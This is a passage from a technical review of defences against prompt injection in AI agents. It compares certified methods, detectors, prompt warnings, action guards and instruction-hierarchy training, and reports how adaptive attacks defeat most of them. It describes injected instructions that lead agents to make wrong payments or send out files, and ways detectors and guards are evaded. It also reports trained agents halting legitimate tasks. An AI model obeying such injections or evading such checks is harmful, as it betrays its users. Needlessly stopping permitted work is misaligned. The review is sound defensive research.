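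The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and there are enough documents, the chosen set is very likely to be clean. The guarantee also assumes a reliable contradiction detector. With ten documents, two of them malicious, the theorem requires the detector to report false contradictions between clean answers less than about 6% of the time, and the limit becomes stricter as the number of clean documents grows. The detector's overall error rate was about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those rates include other kinds of error, so the comparison is rough, but the condition may not hold in practice. Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack has to change the answer and will therefore cause a contradiction. This is less convincing for an agent, which could give the right answer and also take an action that nobody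 asked for.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, which limits how far an attacker can shift a numerical representation of the retrieved passages' meaning. It does not guarantee that the final answer is correct. The defence computes this representation for different combinations of passages and picks a combination close to most of the others. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are clean. If two of ten passages are malicious, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is enough, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are clean, which is too few. In one test with 20% of the passages poisoned, accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. Tan and colleagues designed the defence mainly against false facts, not injected instructions.

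### Certifying a robot's movements

Agents take actions as well as produce text, and the closest extension of the patch proofs to actions comes from robotics. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output numbers that control the next few movements of a robot arm. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapted PatchCleanser's masks to these models. The attacker can put anything in one region of limited size in each camera view, and the region can move during the task.

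PatchCleanser checks whether the classifier gives the same label under different masks. A robot's movements are continuous, so two masked images will almost never produce exactly the same numbers. CertVLA instead checks whether the movements are close enough. Let Aᵢ be the movement the model chooses with mask i on the image, and Aᵢⱼ its choice after adding a second mask j. The defence accepts Aᵢ if, for every second mask,

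d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / (Qᵢⱼ + ε) ≤ τ

Here d measures the difference between two movements, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Qᵢⱼ is the 95th percentile of that difference for a given pair of masks, measured across decisions in runs without an attack. Each pair needs its own scale because hiding the object the robot has to pick up usually changes its movement more than hiding a corner of the table. The tolerance τ is the same for all pairs. It is different from the τ in RobustRAG's guarantee, which is a score.

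As in PatchCleanser, one of the second masks must cover everything the attacker changed. The accepted movement is close to the one the model produced with that mask in place, so the attacker's effect on it is limited.

A robot makes many such decisions in one task, and each movement changes what its cameras show next. CertVLA therefore certifies a whole run only if every decision passes. If each decision passed 95% of the time, independently of the others, a run of 20 decisions would pass only 36% of the time. When no movement passes the check, the robot continues with the best candidate found, and the run loses its certificate.

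Even a certified run may fail at its task. The proof shows that the robot's movements stayed close to ones the model would have made without seeing the attacker's region, but those movements may be wrong if the masks hid something important. To conclude that the robot will succeed, Lu and colleagues must also assume that every run within the tolerance completes the task. They support this assumption with tests on masked images but do not prove it for any particular task.

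In simulated tasks with patch attacks, the average results for four models were as follows.

| Model | Task completed with the defence | Completed and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (retrained with masks) | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

For the last column, Lu and colleagues ran particular attacks and counted the runs that succeeded and passed every check. PatchCleanser's certified robust accuracy is instead a lower limit for every permitted patch. A run's certificate holds whatever the patch contained, but a different patch might leave fewer runs with certificates. Lu and colleagues set the tolerance so that up to half of the runs without an attack could be expected to fail the check. A looser tolerance would produce more certificates, but each would allow the attacker more influence.

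On a real robot arm that picked up and placed objects, π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials with no attack, 40% with a printed patch and 60% with the patch and the defence. Only 30% of the trials were both successful and certified. Each condition had ten trials, so the defence's apparent benefit amounts to two more successes, which could easily be chance.

In simulation, larger masks reduced the number of both completed and certified runs because they hid more of what the robot needed. Using more, smaller masks increased the number of certified runs but required more computation. With 64 masks, one decision could require running the model 4,096 times with two masks applied, although the defence usually stops earlier.

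### Counting sources that are really independent

An agent that pays invoices has to get the payee, the amount and the account number right. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) certifies actions like this by comparing sources. The model reads each document separately and extracts the values, and ordinary software checks whether enough sources agree. If they don't, the software abstains and passes the payment to a person.

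RobustRAG counts passages, which can mislead if several come from the same source. Pandey and colleagues instead count the smallest number of organisations or systems an attacker would have to corrupt to remove every piece of evidence for a fact, so extra copies of one false document don't raise the count. For example, if a national government copies a company's entry from the United Nations sanctions list, the two entries count as one source because an attacker who corrupts the UN list affects both.

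Let N be the number of independent sources and k the most that an attacker can corrupt. The true value has at least N − k votes, and a false value has at most k. The software accepts a value only if it is the only one with at least N − k votes. A false value can't reach that number if k is less than N − k, which is the same as

N > 2k

The software therefore needs at least three sources in total to tolerate one corrupt source, five to tolerate two, and seven to tolerate three. With only two sources, one of them corrupt, it can detect that they disagree but cannot tell which is right. It can stay safe by abstaining, but an attacker can then block the payment.

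Pandey and colleagues then measured how often real data meets the condition. They examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, and 450 packages from npm, a large public collection of software.

| Data | One source | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions entries | 74.6% | 25.4% | 14.9% |
| npm packages, before checking for shared origins | – | – | 16.4% |
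| npm packages, after checking | – | – | 0% |

The sanctions figures are upper limits, because authorities in different countries may still rely on the same information. For the npm packages, the evidence concerned whether a package really came from the code repository it named. Some packages seemed to have three sources of evidence, but two of these depended on GitHub, so someone who took over the repository could forge both. The same problem affected a sample of 300 packages from PyPI, a similar collection for Python, where about 32% seemed to have three sources but none did. Two sources were enough to detect a false entry in the npm registry whenever the repository contradicted it, but not to identify the true value without help.

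Some values normally have only one source. A supplier's account number, for example, may appear only on the invoice, so the software relies on a list of approved accounts and a check of the account holder's name at the bank. The guarantee then depends on the attacker being unable to change either one.

The researchers also tested the defence on five models. Each model handled 54 payments in which one of five documents contained an injected instruction, and 26 payments without an attack. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored every injection. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, always followed the injected instruction when they read the corrupted document alone. When those four read all the documents together without the defence, they proposed a wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. With the certified defence, no model made a wrong payment, and the defence blocked only one harmless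 payment, with Claude Opus 4.8. Because each model faced only 54 attacks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. The proof gives a stronger guarantee, but it assumes that the model reads uncorrupted documents correctly. The same model reads every source, so a systematic reading error could produce several matching wrong votes. The researchers also did not test the live models against a fully adaptive attacker.

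### An agent that reads one page

Splitting a page into passages does not create more independent evidence about what it contains. Suppose a user asks an agent when the town swimming pool opens on Sunday. The council's page gives the time once, and a visitor's comment on it gives a different time. If the software splits the page into ten passages and runs the model on each, eight may contain nothing about Sunday. The other two would disagree, and a vote would end in a tie.

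If someone has altered the council's own text, there may be no disagreement to detect, and the page looks the same to the agent whether the time is true or false. Pandey and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that a defence which never acts on a wrong value must abstain when a value has only one source and an attacker can corrupt it, unless the defence can check the value against something the attacker does not control. This holds however the defence counts votes. AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection in agents, also has one source per fact, and the researchers note that any defence relying on agreement between sources would abstain throughout.

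This limits what an agent can safely learn from a page, but some defences don't need a second source. An instruction in the comment to email the user's files to a stranger would be wrong whatever the opening hours are. Policy gates and information-flow systems, which restrict an agent's actions according to fixed rules or the origin of its data, can block the email without checking whether anything on the page is true.

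Another difficulty is limiting how much an attacker can insert. A photograph has a fixed area, and a search engine usually makes it hard for one attacker to fill most of the top ten results. But a visitor who can leave one comment on a web page can often leave twenty, each of any length. RobustRAG tolerates unlimited text in one passage, but not an unlimited number of malicious passages. Since the page itself doesn't limit the attacker, the website or the agent's software has to.

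Screenshots are a more promising case. If an attacker controls only one advertising space of known size, the attack fits the patch threat model. The masking argument doesn't depend on what the region contains, so it covers readable instructions as well as computed pixels. But the masks have to leave the page usable. PatchCleanser's masks for a 2% patch hide about 8% of the picture, and the certificate requires two masks at once. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each mask would be a square about 400 pixels wide, which could hide a price or the button the agent needs. A shopping agent that cannot see the cheapest offer may reasonably choose another product, and the defence would then detect a disagreement even though nobody had attacked the page.

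Agreement between an agent's possible outputs is also hard to define. Two good summaries of a page can share few sentences. For longer texts, RobustRAG had another model score the biographies, but a guaranteed score of 46.6 out of 100 doesn't show which statements are safe. CertVLA's definition of closeness suits a robot arm that moves a few millimetres further than expected, but not an email address, where changing one letter may send a message to the wrong person. Agents may also take harmless actions in different orders, so a strict comparison would cause many false alarms.

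Pandey and colleagues avoid much of this by fixing the type of action, the permitted sources and the spending limit from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content, so the sources supply only the remaining details. This works for a routine payment, but many people use agents for tasks where the next step depends on what a page says. The voting must also finish before the agent acts, because if separate runs of the model could send emails, a run that read a malicious passage could do harm even if it lost the vote.

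The guarantees for models that process images and text together have a similar gap. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) reviewed defences and concluded that certification works most naturally for individual components, such as the part that processes an image. Certifying the whole system remains difficult because the system also combines the image with text, writes an answer token by token and follows instructions. Current guarantees therefore largely exclude attacks that take control of the model's behaviour. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024), an early attempt to defend against such attacks, used many altered copies of each image and described the defence as certifiable. The defence lowered the success rate of patch attacks to under 5% on two models, but this rate was measured, not proven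 as a limit.

### Masking without a certificate

Other researchers use masks but don't provide a proof. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, found that attacks on vision-language models often depend on a small part of the image. A vision-language model turns an image into a series of tokens, much as it does with text. The researchers masked short stretches of these tokens one at a time. Most of the masks had no effect on the attack, but a few stopped it.

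Their defence, Gradient-guided Token Masking, estimates how strongly each image token influences the model's internal state just before it writes its first word. It then blanks out the most influential 5% before the model answers. This takes one additional calculation and raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

The defence worked very well against attacks prepared without it in mind. This was not obvious beforehand, because Karmon and colleagues had found that the most influential pixels in a classifier seldom led back to the patch. Fixed patches 80 and 100 pixels wide had made Qwen2-VL, a small open model, write the attacker's chosen text 100% of the time, and the defence reduced this to zero. It was less effective against a larger patch whose position varied, reducing the attack's success rate from 48.2% to 13.6%. These tests measured the model's text, not an agent's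 actions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under several simplifying assumptions, their measure ranks tokens almost in order of their influence on the attack. They do not prove that removing 5% of the tokens will stop an attack, or that a new attack will depend on so few tokens.

The defence removes tokens from every image, including harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of ability as almost negligible in their main results, but an additional test shows larger losses. Accuracy on questions about tiny objects in large images fell from 67.6% to 61.8%, and the score on a general test fell from 62.3 to 56.8. A web agent that has to read small text on a crowded page might perform noticeably worse.

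The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to make the model produce forbidden content. The attackers could change every pixel of the image by a limited amount. With the smaller limit, the best adaptive attack succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 82.7% with no defence. With the larger limit, it succeeded 31.8% of the time, compared with 68.2%. In earlier tests of the same kind, the defence had kept the success rate below 1% at both limits against attackers who had not adapted to it.

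## Training, detection and warnings, and how often they fail

The certificates published so far do not cover everything an agent might do after reading a web page, so developers rely on mitigations that work at different points in the agent's loop. In the swimming pool example, the developer can put a warning about untrusted text in the system prompt before the agent opens the page. When the page arrives, software can mark its text as untrusted, or a detector can inspect and block it. The company that made the model may have trained it to ignore instructions in such text. If the model tries to send an email, a guard can compare that action with what the user wanted.

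In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) compared several of these measures on the same attacks. They used the AgentDojo tests and an agent running on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google. The attacks were fixed, meaning their text did not depend on the model or the defence.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
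| None | 39.5% | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| Repeating the user's request | 34.1% | 64.4% | 83.5% |
| Marking untrusted text | 43.9% | 55.8% | 80.4% |
| Detector (Prompt Guard 2) | 16.1% | 42.9% | 84.5% |
| Training (SecAlign++) | 1.1% | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| Training (RAISED) | 1.0% | 80.5% | 83.5% |

Training did far better than the other measures here. The detector more than halved the attack success rate, but the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks, probably because blocking a tool result also removes information the agent needed.

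### Warnings and marks in the prompt

Spotlighting, the marking method in the table, puts special markers around untrusted text and tells the model how to treat whatever is between them. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Neither method needs training or a second model, but like ordinary separators, they cannot force the model to treat the untrusted text differently. On Nemotron, the other main model in the study, spotlighting made almost no difference to attack success (11.4%, compared with 11.7% with no defence), while sandwiching reduced it to 6.3%.

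The evidence on warnings is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues' large study of command-line agents found that stricter instructions in the prompt were the most effective single defence they tried, although the effect on ordinary tasks varied between models. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found no benefit from three published warnings. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, uses web pages with a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice from the site, and a warning can help only if the model recognises that it applies to what is on the screen. The pages compromised a browser agent 89.3% of the time with no defence and between 89.4% and 93.7% of the time with the warnings.

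Giving the model a few worked examples of cautious behaviour had a larger effect on an agent that sees only screenshots, lowering its compromise rate from 92.0% to 36.9%. The browser agent's rate was still 90.9% with the examples.

### Detectors that screen what the agent reads

A detector is usually a small classifier that scores each tool result. If the score is above a threshold, the software removes the result or stops the task. A lower threshold catches more injections but also blocks more harmless text, so researchers often compare detectors at the threshold that produces false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. Most detectors do not receive the user's request, so they have to classify from the text alone whether an instruction belongs there.

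*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) makes this comparison for fifteen detectors on three test sets. One test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming questions. The other two contain the results of agents' tool calls, and one of these, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the share of injections that four of the detectors caught.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
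|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A detector's rank on BIPIA was almost unrelated to its rank on AgentDojo (a correlation of 0.01). Differences in training data explain at least part of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, while the Horizon-Labs detector was trained on text resembling what agents read and on none of the three test sets. A developer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have had almost no protection in AgentDojo at that threshold.

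At its default threshold, PIGuard caught more but flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. One of them was a short message confirming a password change. Because a single false alarm can end a task, this would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. If each item has a chance p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among n items is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is the same arithmetic that favours a persistent attacker, now working against the defender.

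Long documents cause the same problem when a detector examines them piece by piece. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeFuse, a detector for injected instructions meant to take effect later in a conversation. It scores overlapping windows of 15 words and gives the document its highest window score. A 2,000-word document with an injection has 402 windows, so a false alarm rate of 1% per window would become 98% for the document. The researchers tested DeFuse on 500 harmless documents and 500 injected ones at each length.

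| Words in the document | False alarms at the threshold that catches every injection | False alarms at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30.6% |
| 250 | 13.0% | 58.4% |
| 500 | 5.6% | 85.6% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 98.4% |
| 2,000 | 29.6% | 100.0% |

The middle column depends on a single document, the injected one that is hardest to detect, which may be why it dips at 500 words. DeFuse still ranked injected documents above harmless ones almost perfectly at every length, so a developer could fix much of the problem by raising the threshold for longer documents.

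Surrounding harmless text, which barely affected undefended models in the experiments described earlier, therefore matters a good deal to this kind of detector.

DeFuse's protection also depends on the choice of threshold. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, delayed instructions succeeded 34.3% of the time with no defence. That fell to 3.0% when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless tool results, but only to 25.8% when it allowed them on 0.1%. Szczepaniak and colleagues note that they have not hardened DeFuse against an attacker who adapts to it.

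Detectors also do better against some kinds of attack than others. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested a defence that finds injected text and removes it. Attacks that tried to give the agent a new objective succeeded only 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for attacks that misrepresented what the agent had observed and 12.1% for those that misrepresented the current state of the task. Most benchmarks contain mainly the first kind, so their results may overstate how well such a defence works.

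### Guards that check the proposed action

A guard can check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task without having to recognise an injection. DeAction, one of the defences in the AdaptiveVPI benchmark, gives a second model the current screenshot, the user's request, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action. On fixed attack pages, it reduced the compromise rate from 89.3% to 70.4% for the browser agent and from 92.0% to 60.9% for the screenshot agent.

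DeAction also interrupted ordinary work. On harmless pages, some with a cookie banner, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. An agent looking for a cheap television may have to click a cookie banner, even though the click has little to do with its task.

A guard can assess an action only from the information it has. In AdaptiveVPI, the screenshot doesn't show where a button leads, so DeAction has to assess the click without that information. An attack may also need only the kind of action that is normal for the task, as with WebMirage's clicks on the wrong product. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues found a similar weakness in a defence that checks tool use against a policy. It lowered the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent generally used the tools its task required but with wrong values.

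### Training a model to rank its instructions

Training changes the model itself. The goal is often an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of who may overrule whom, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. In OpenAI's current version, the company's own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool results come last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the policy precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i. Going down the ranking, the set of acceptable responses becomes

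Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, or Bᵢ₋₁ if no response satisfies both

If a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model cannot satisfy both, so it should disregard the user's request. This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but it does not determine whether the user has authorised an instruction that conflicts with no other instruction.

A model learns to imitate the policy from examples instead of carrying out this calculation, and the imitation can fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed a lower-ranking instruction over a higher-ranking one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions that another model wrote to defeat it. In tests by people who adapted their attacks, the trained version kept to the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the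 time, compared with 63.8% before training. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

In SecAlign, a more specialised method, developers insert an unrelated instruction into the text accompanying an ordinary request. They then train the model to prefer a response that answers the request over one that follows the inserted instruction. The software passes trusted and untrusted text to the model in separately labelled messages to indicate where each came from. A later version, Meta-SecAlign, had been the best-defended open model, according to *SecPO* by Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), some of whom also developed Meta-SecAlign.

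Chen and colleagues identified two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign. It had practised only on simple injections, and its training compared it with the wrong standard. To see the second problem, let P be the logarithm of how many times likelier a model is to write the safe response than the unsafe one. Leaving out a constant, the training tries to increase the margin

P(trained model, injected text) − P(original model, comparison text)

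Meta-SecAlign compares the model being trained with the original model, giving both the text that contains the injection. Suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to write the unsafe response as the safe one. A trained model that is equally likely to write either has improved a hundredfold, so the example receives little further weight in training. SecPO instead gives the original model the text without the injection. The original model might then be 1,000 times as likely to write the safe response as the unsafe one, and the same trained model would still fall short of it by a factor of 1,000.

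Ideally, a model would respond to text containing an injection exactly as the original model would have responded to the same text without the injection. Dhouib and colleagues independently arrived at the same ideal in RAISED, which trains a model to reproduce its own word-by-word predictions for the clean text.

SecPO also replaces the simple practice injections with stronger ones found by an automated attacker. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CoDeL*, likewise argue that a fixed set of obvious injections teaches a model superficial cues, and they keep changing the attacks during training. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a 27-billion-parameter model, stronger practice attacks alone cut one adaptive attack's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%. The new comparison cut it further, to 13.3%.

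### What happens when the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of these defences against attackers who knew or could probe the defence, had plenty of computing power and kept revising their attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero in fixed tests.

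| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Three detectors (Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor) | – | over 90% |
| PIGuard | – | 71% |

Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. An automated attack that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and the rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked. A few of the twelve defences were instead meant to stop users from obtaining forbidden content, and they failed about as often.

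Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. Counting a case as lost if any participant succeeds is a harsh standard, but a reasonable one for an agent that reads the open web, where anyone can try and one success may be enough.

The AdaptiveVPI tests extended this approach to agents that look at web pages. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights, and could try up to ten versions of a page. An attack counted as successful if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before any alarm went off. The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

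| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (guard) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

The averages cover 11 defences for the browser agent and 10 for the screenshot agent. They rose by only 11 and 14 percentage points, respectively, because most of the defences had hardly worked against the fixed pages either. The average of about 92% therefore mainly reflects weak defences on a vulnerable model. The effect of adaptation is clearest for SnapGuard. Its low rate on fixed pages was partly accidental, because nearly all of its alarms came from a general property of the pages' appearance rather than from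 the instructions in the pop-ups.

SecPO is the main exception to this pattern so far. Chen and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.6-27B with three adaptive attacks not used in training. One of these attacks had defeated Meta-SecAlign in a study by Nasr and colleagues, which one of SecPO's developers had also worked on.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
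| Following instructions, best of three adaptive attacks | 100.0% | 94.0% | 13.3% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, adaptive attack | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Fixed attacks succeed about equally often against the two trained models, but the success rates of adaptive attacks differ by 70 points or more. The AgentDojo result, which is more relevant to agents, covers 80 cases with up to 800 attempts at each, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. SecPO failed in seven of the 80 cases, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 17% by chance alone. Successful attacks also cost more, averaging $34.90 each compared with $5.92 before. In a separate test with fixed attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 140 cases and still completed the user's task in 75 of them.

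SecPO's training used only text, but it also protected the model against instructions written on images. In three tests with up to 1,600 attempts per case, no attack succeeded against SecPO, while between 77% and 100% succeeded against Meta-SecAlign. The tests used only images with readable words, so they don't show whether SecPO protects against images whose pixels are computed to steer the model.

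### How far results from small models carry over

Many of these studies use open models because researchers can retrain them and run thousands of attacks cheaply, so the results may not apply to leading commercial models. With no defence, about nine in ten of the AdaptiveVPI pages redirected Qwen3-VL-8B, so the model had very little resistance of its own for a warning or detector to strengthen. But in the AgentDojo-style tests described earlier, a standard injected text never redirected agents running on GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Commercial agents may also combine several defences, so a test of one defence on one model cannot predict how often those agents fail.

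Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that pages adapted to Qwen3-VL-8B also compromised agents running on Gemma-4-12B and the 30-billion-parameter Muse-Glimmer, at average rates between 84% and 95%. These pages transferred far better than WebMirage's computed pictures did between model families. But all three models are small by current standards.

More capable models aren't safer against every kind of attack. Szczepaniak and colleagues gave seven models the same malicious goals, both as immediate instructions and as instructions meant to take effect later. Grok-4.20, a commercial model from xAI, never followed the immediate instructions but carried out 34.2% of the delayed ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, the rates were zero and 2.1%. A test with only immediate instructions would have shown no difference in safety between the two models. Most of the attacks in Nasr and colleagues'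 tests of detectors succeeded, even though those tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of 2025.

### What the defences cost

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained a detector on their own attack pages. The compromise rate fell from 87.0% to zero for the browser agent and from 91.5% to zero for the screenshot agent. However, the false alarm rate on similar pages with a harmless pop-up rose from 1.1% to 76.7% and 38.9% respectively. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The starting compromise rates match those for the fixed pages, so the zero rates probably don't apply to an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

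Training the main model can have a less visible drawback. Dhouib and colleagues found that some trained agents stopped partway through a legitimate task when the next step depended on a tool result. In one example, the user had authorised a password change and told the agent to finish without further help. The original agent found the verification code with its tools and completed the change, but the trained agent asked the user for it. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which agents often have to act on what they read, SecAlign++ reduced Gemma's completion rate from 61.7% to 45.6%. RAISED, whose training included legitimate guidance in tool results, kept it at 60.0%. Chen and colleagues saw no such loss with SecPO on a larger model, which completed 71.7% of the same tasks with or without the training.

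A model can also resist an injection by leaving out text that the user needed. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed 1,168 examples that distinguish this failure from correct handling of the inserted text. In one, the user wants a list of the universities in a document, and someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the insertion, one that adds Stanford to the list has correctly treated the question as part of the document, and one that does neither has ignored the insertion. The researchers define security as the share of examples in which a model does not follow the insertion, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore it.

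None of the 48 combinations of model, settings and defence did well on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B had a fidelity of 96.5% but a security of 47.8%. With SecAlign training, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. These figures make SecAlign look worse than it was, because the trained model also handled the inserted text correctly more often (70.1% of the time, up from 57.1%). It answered correctly in many examples where the original model had followed the insertion. At least part of the loss in fidelity is avoidable, since further training of a smaller SecAlign model reduced the share of insertions it ignored in editing tasks from 53.5% to 16.8%, while it followed fewer than 1% of them.

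How much omission a developer should accept depends on what the agent does. Hermon and colleagues show that, if the only choices are to keep a suspicious passage or drop it, the software should drop it when the probability that it is malicious exceeds

cost of omission / (cost of omission + cost of a successful attack)

No single threshold for removing suspicious sentences suits both a payment agent and a translator. For an agent that makes payments, a successful attack might be 99 times as harmful as wrongly removing a sentence, so it should remove any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. A translator might consider a wrongly removed sentence three times as harmful as a successful attack, which puts the threshold at 75%.

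### Why a low failure rate is not a certificate

A test and a certificate put limits on opposite sides of the same unknown number. Take a set of inputs and a stated limit on the attacker. The worst-case failure rate is the share of inputs on which at least one permitted attack would succeed. Testing may find only some of those attacks, while a certificate rules them all out for the inputs it covers. So

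failure rate in tests ≤ worst-case failure rate ≤ 1 − certified share

PatchCleanser mislabelled 16.1% of ImageNet pictures with no attack. Its certified robust accuracy was 62.1%, meaning that it provably labels that share correctly despite any patch covering 2% of the picture. Its worst-case error rate under such a patch is therefore between 16.1% and 37.9%. For SecPO on the 80 AgentDojo cases, the lower limit is 8.8%, and the upper limit is 100% because no proof covers any of the cases. Lower limits can rise a lot with further testing. Meta-SecAlign's was about 2% when researchers had tried only fixed attacks, and close to 80% after they tried adaptive ones.

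An average can also be lower than a particular attacker's success rate. In AdaptiveVPI's adaptive tests, the browser agent's overall compromise rate with DeAction was 74.1%, but only 43.3% on pages that asked it to grant a permission. An attacker can choose one of the other goals, for which the rate was higher. Reporting the most successful of several attacks, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this problem but still covers only the attacks they tried.

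More testing can raise the lower limit, but the upper limit can be reduced only by a proof or by software that makes the harmful action impossible whatever the model writes.

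## Limiting what an agent may do after it has read something

Some defences assume that the model will be misled. They put ordinary software between the model and its tools to block certain actions once the agent has read untrusted text, regardless of the model's output. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think a system can be secure even if its model is not immune to these attacks, as long as untrusted text can never trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that developers can make models immune soon, since adversarial images remain an open problem after more than ten years of research.

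Suppose Maria asks an agent to read today's invoice from a builder and email the amount and due date to Dana in accounts. Someone has added a sentence to the invoice telling the agent to send the company's bank statements to an outside address. An ordinary agent's model reads the invoice before choosing its next tool call, so the added sentence can affect which tool the model uses, who receives the email and what it says.

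### Planning before reading

An agent can instead choose its actions before it sees anything except Maria's request. Most of the six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe use some version of this idea.

| Design | What limits the agent | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
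| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything | Change what those calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual model | The model that plans never sees untrusted text | Change the text that the plan passes along |
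| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before reading anything | Change the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect steps taken before the removal |

If Maria wanted all of this month's invoices, a map-reduce agent would have a separate model check each file and answer only yes or no. An attacker could get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could get the same result by sending a real invoice.

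The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. For Maria's request, it would work like this:

1. A planning model, which has access to the tools, sees only the request. It decides to fetch the invoice, have the amount and due date extracted, and email them to Dana.
2. Ordinary software fetches the invoice and stores it under a name, such as A. The planning model sees the name but not the contents.
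3. A second model, which has no tools, reads A and extracts the amount and date. The software stores its answer as B.
4. The software puts the contents of B into the email and sends it to Dana.

The added sentence reaches only the second model, which cannot send anything. Its length doesn't matter, because Dana's address was already in the plan. A certified patch defence has to assume a maximum patch size, but this argument needs no size limit, because it holds even if the attacker controls everything the second model writes.

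The protection is weaker if the request is to email the contact named on the invoice. The software would then take the address from the invoice too, and insert whatever the attacker had put there. To prevent this, the software has to track where each value came from.

### Tracking where each value came from

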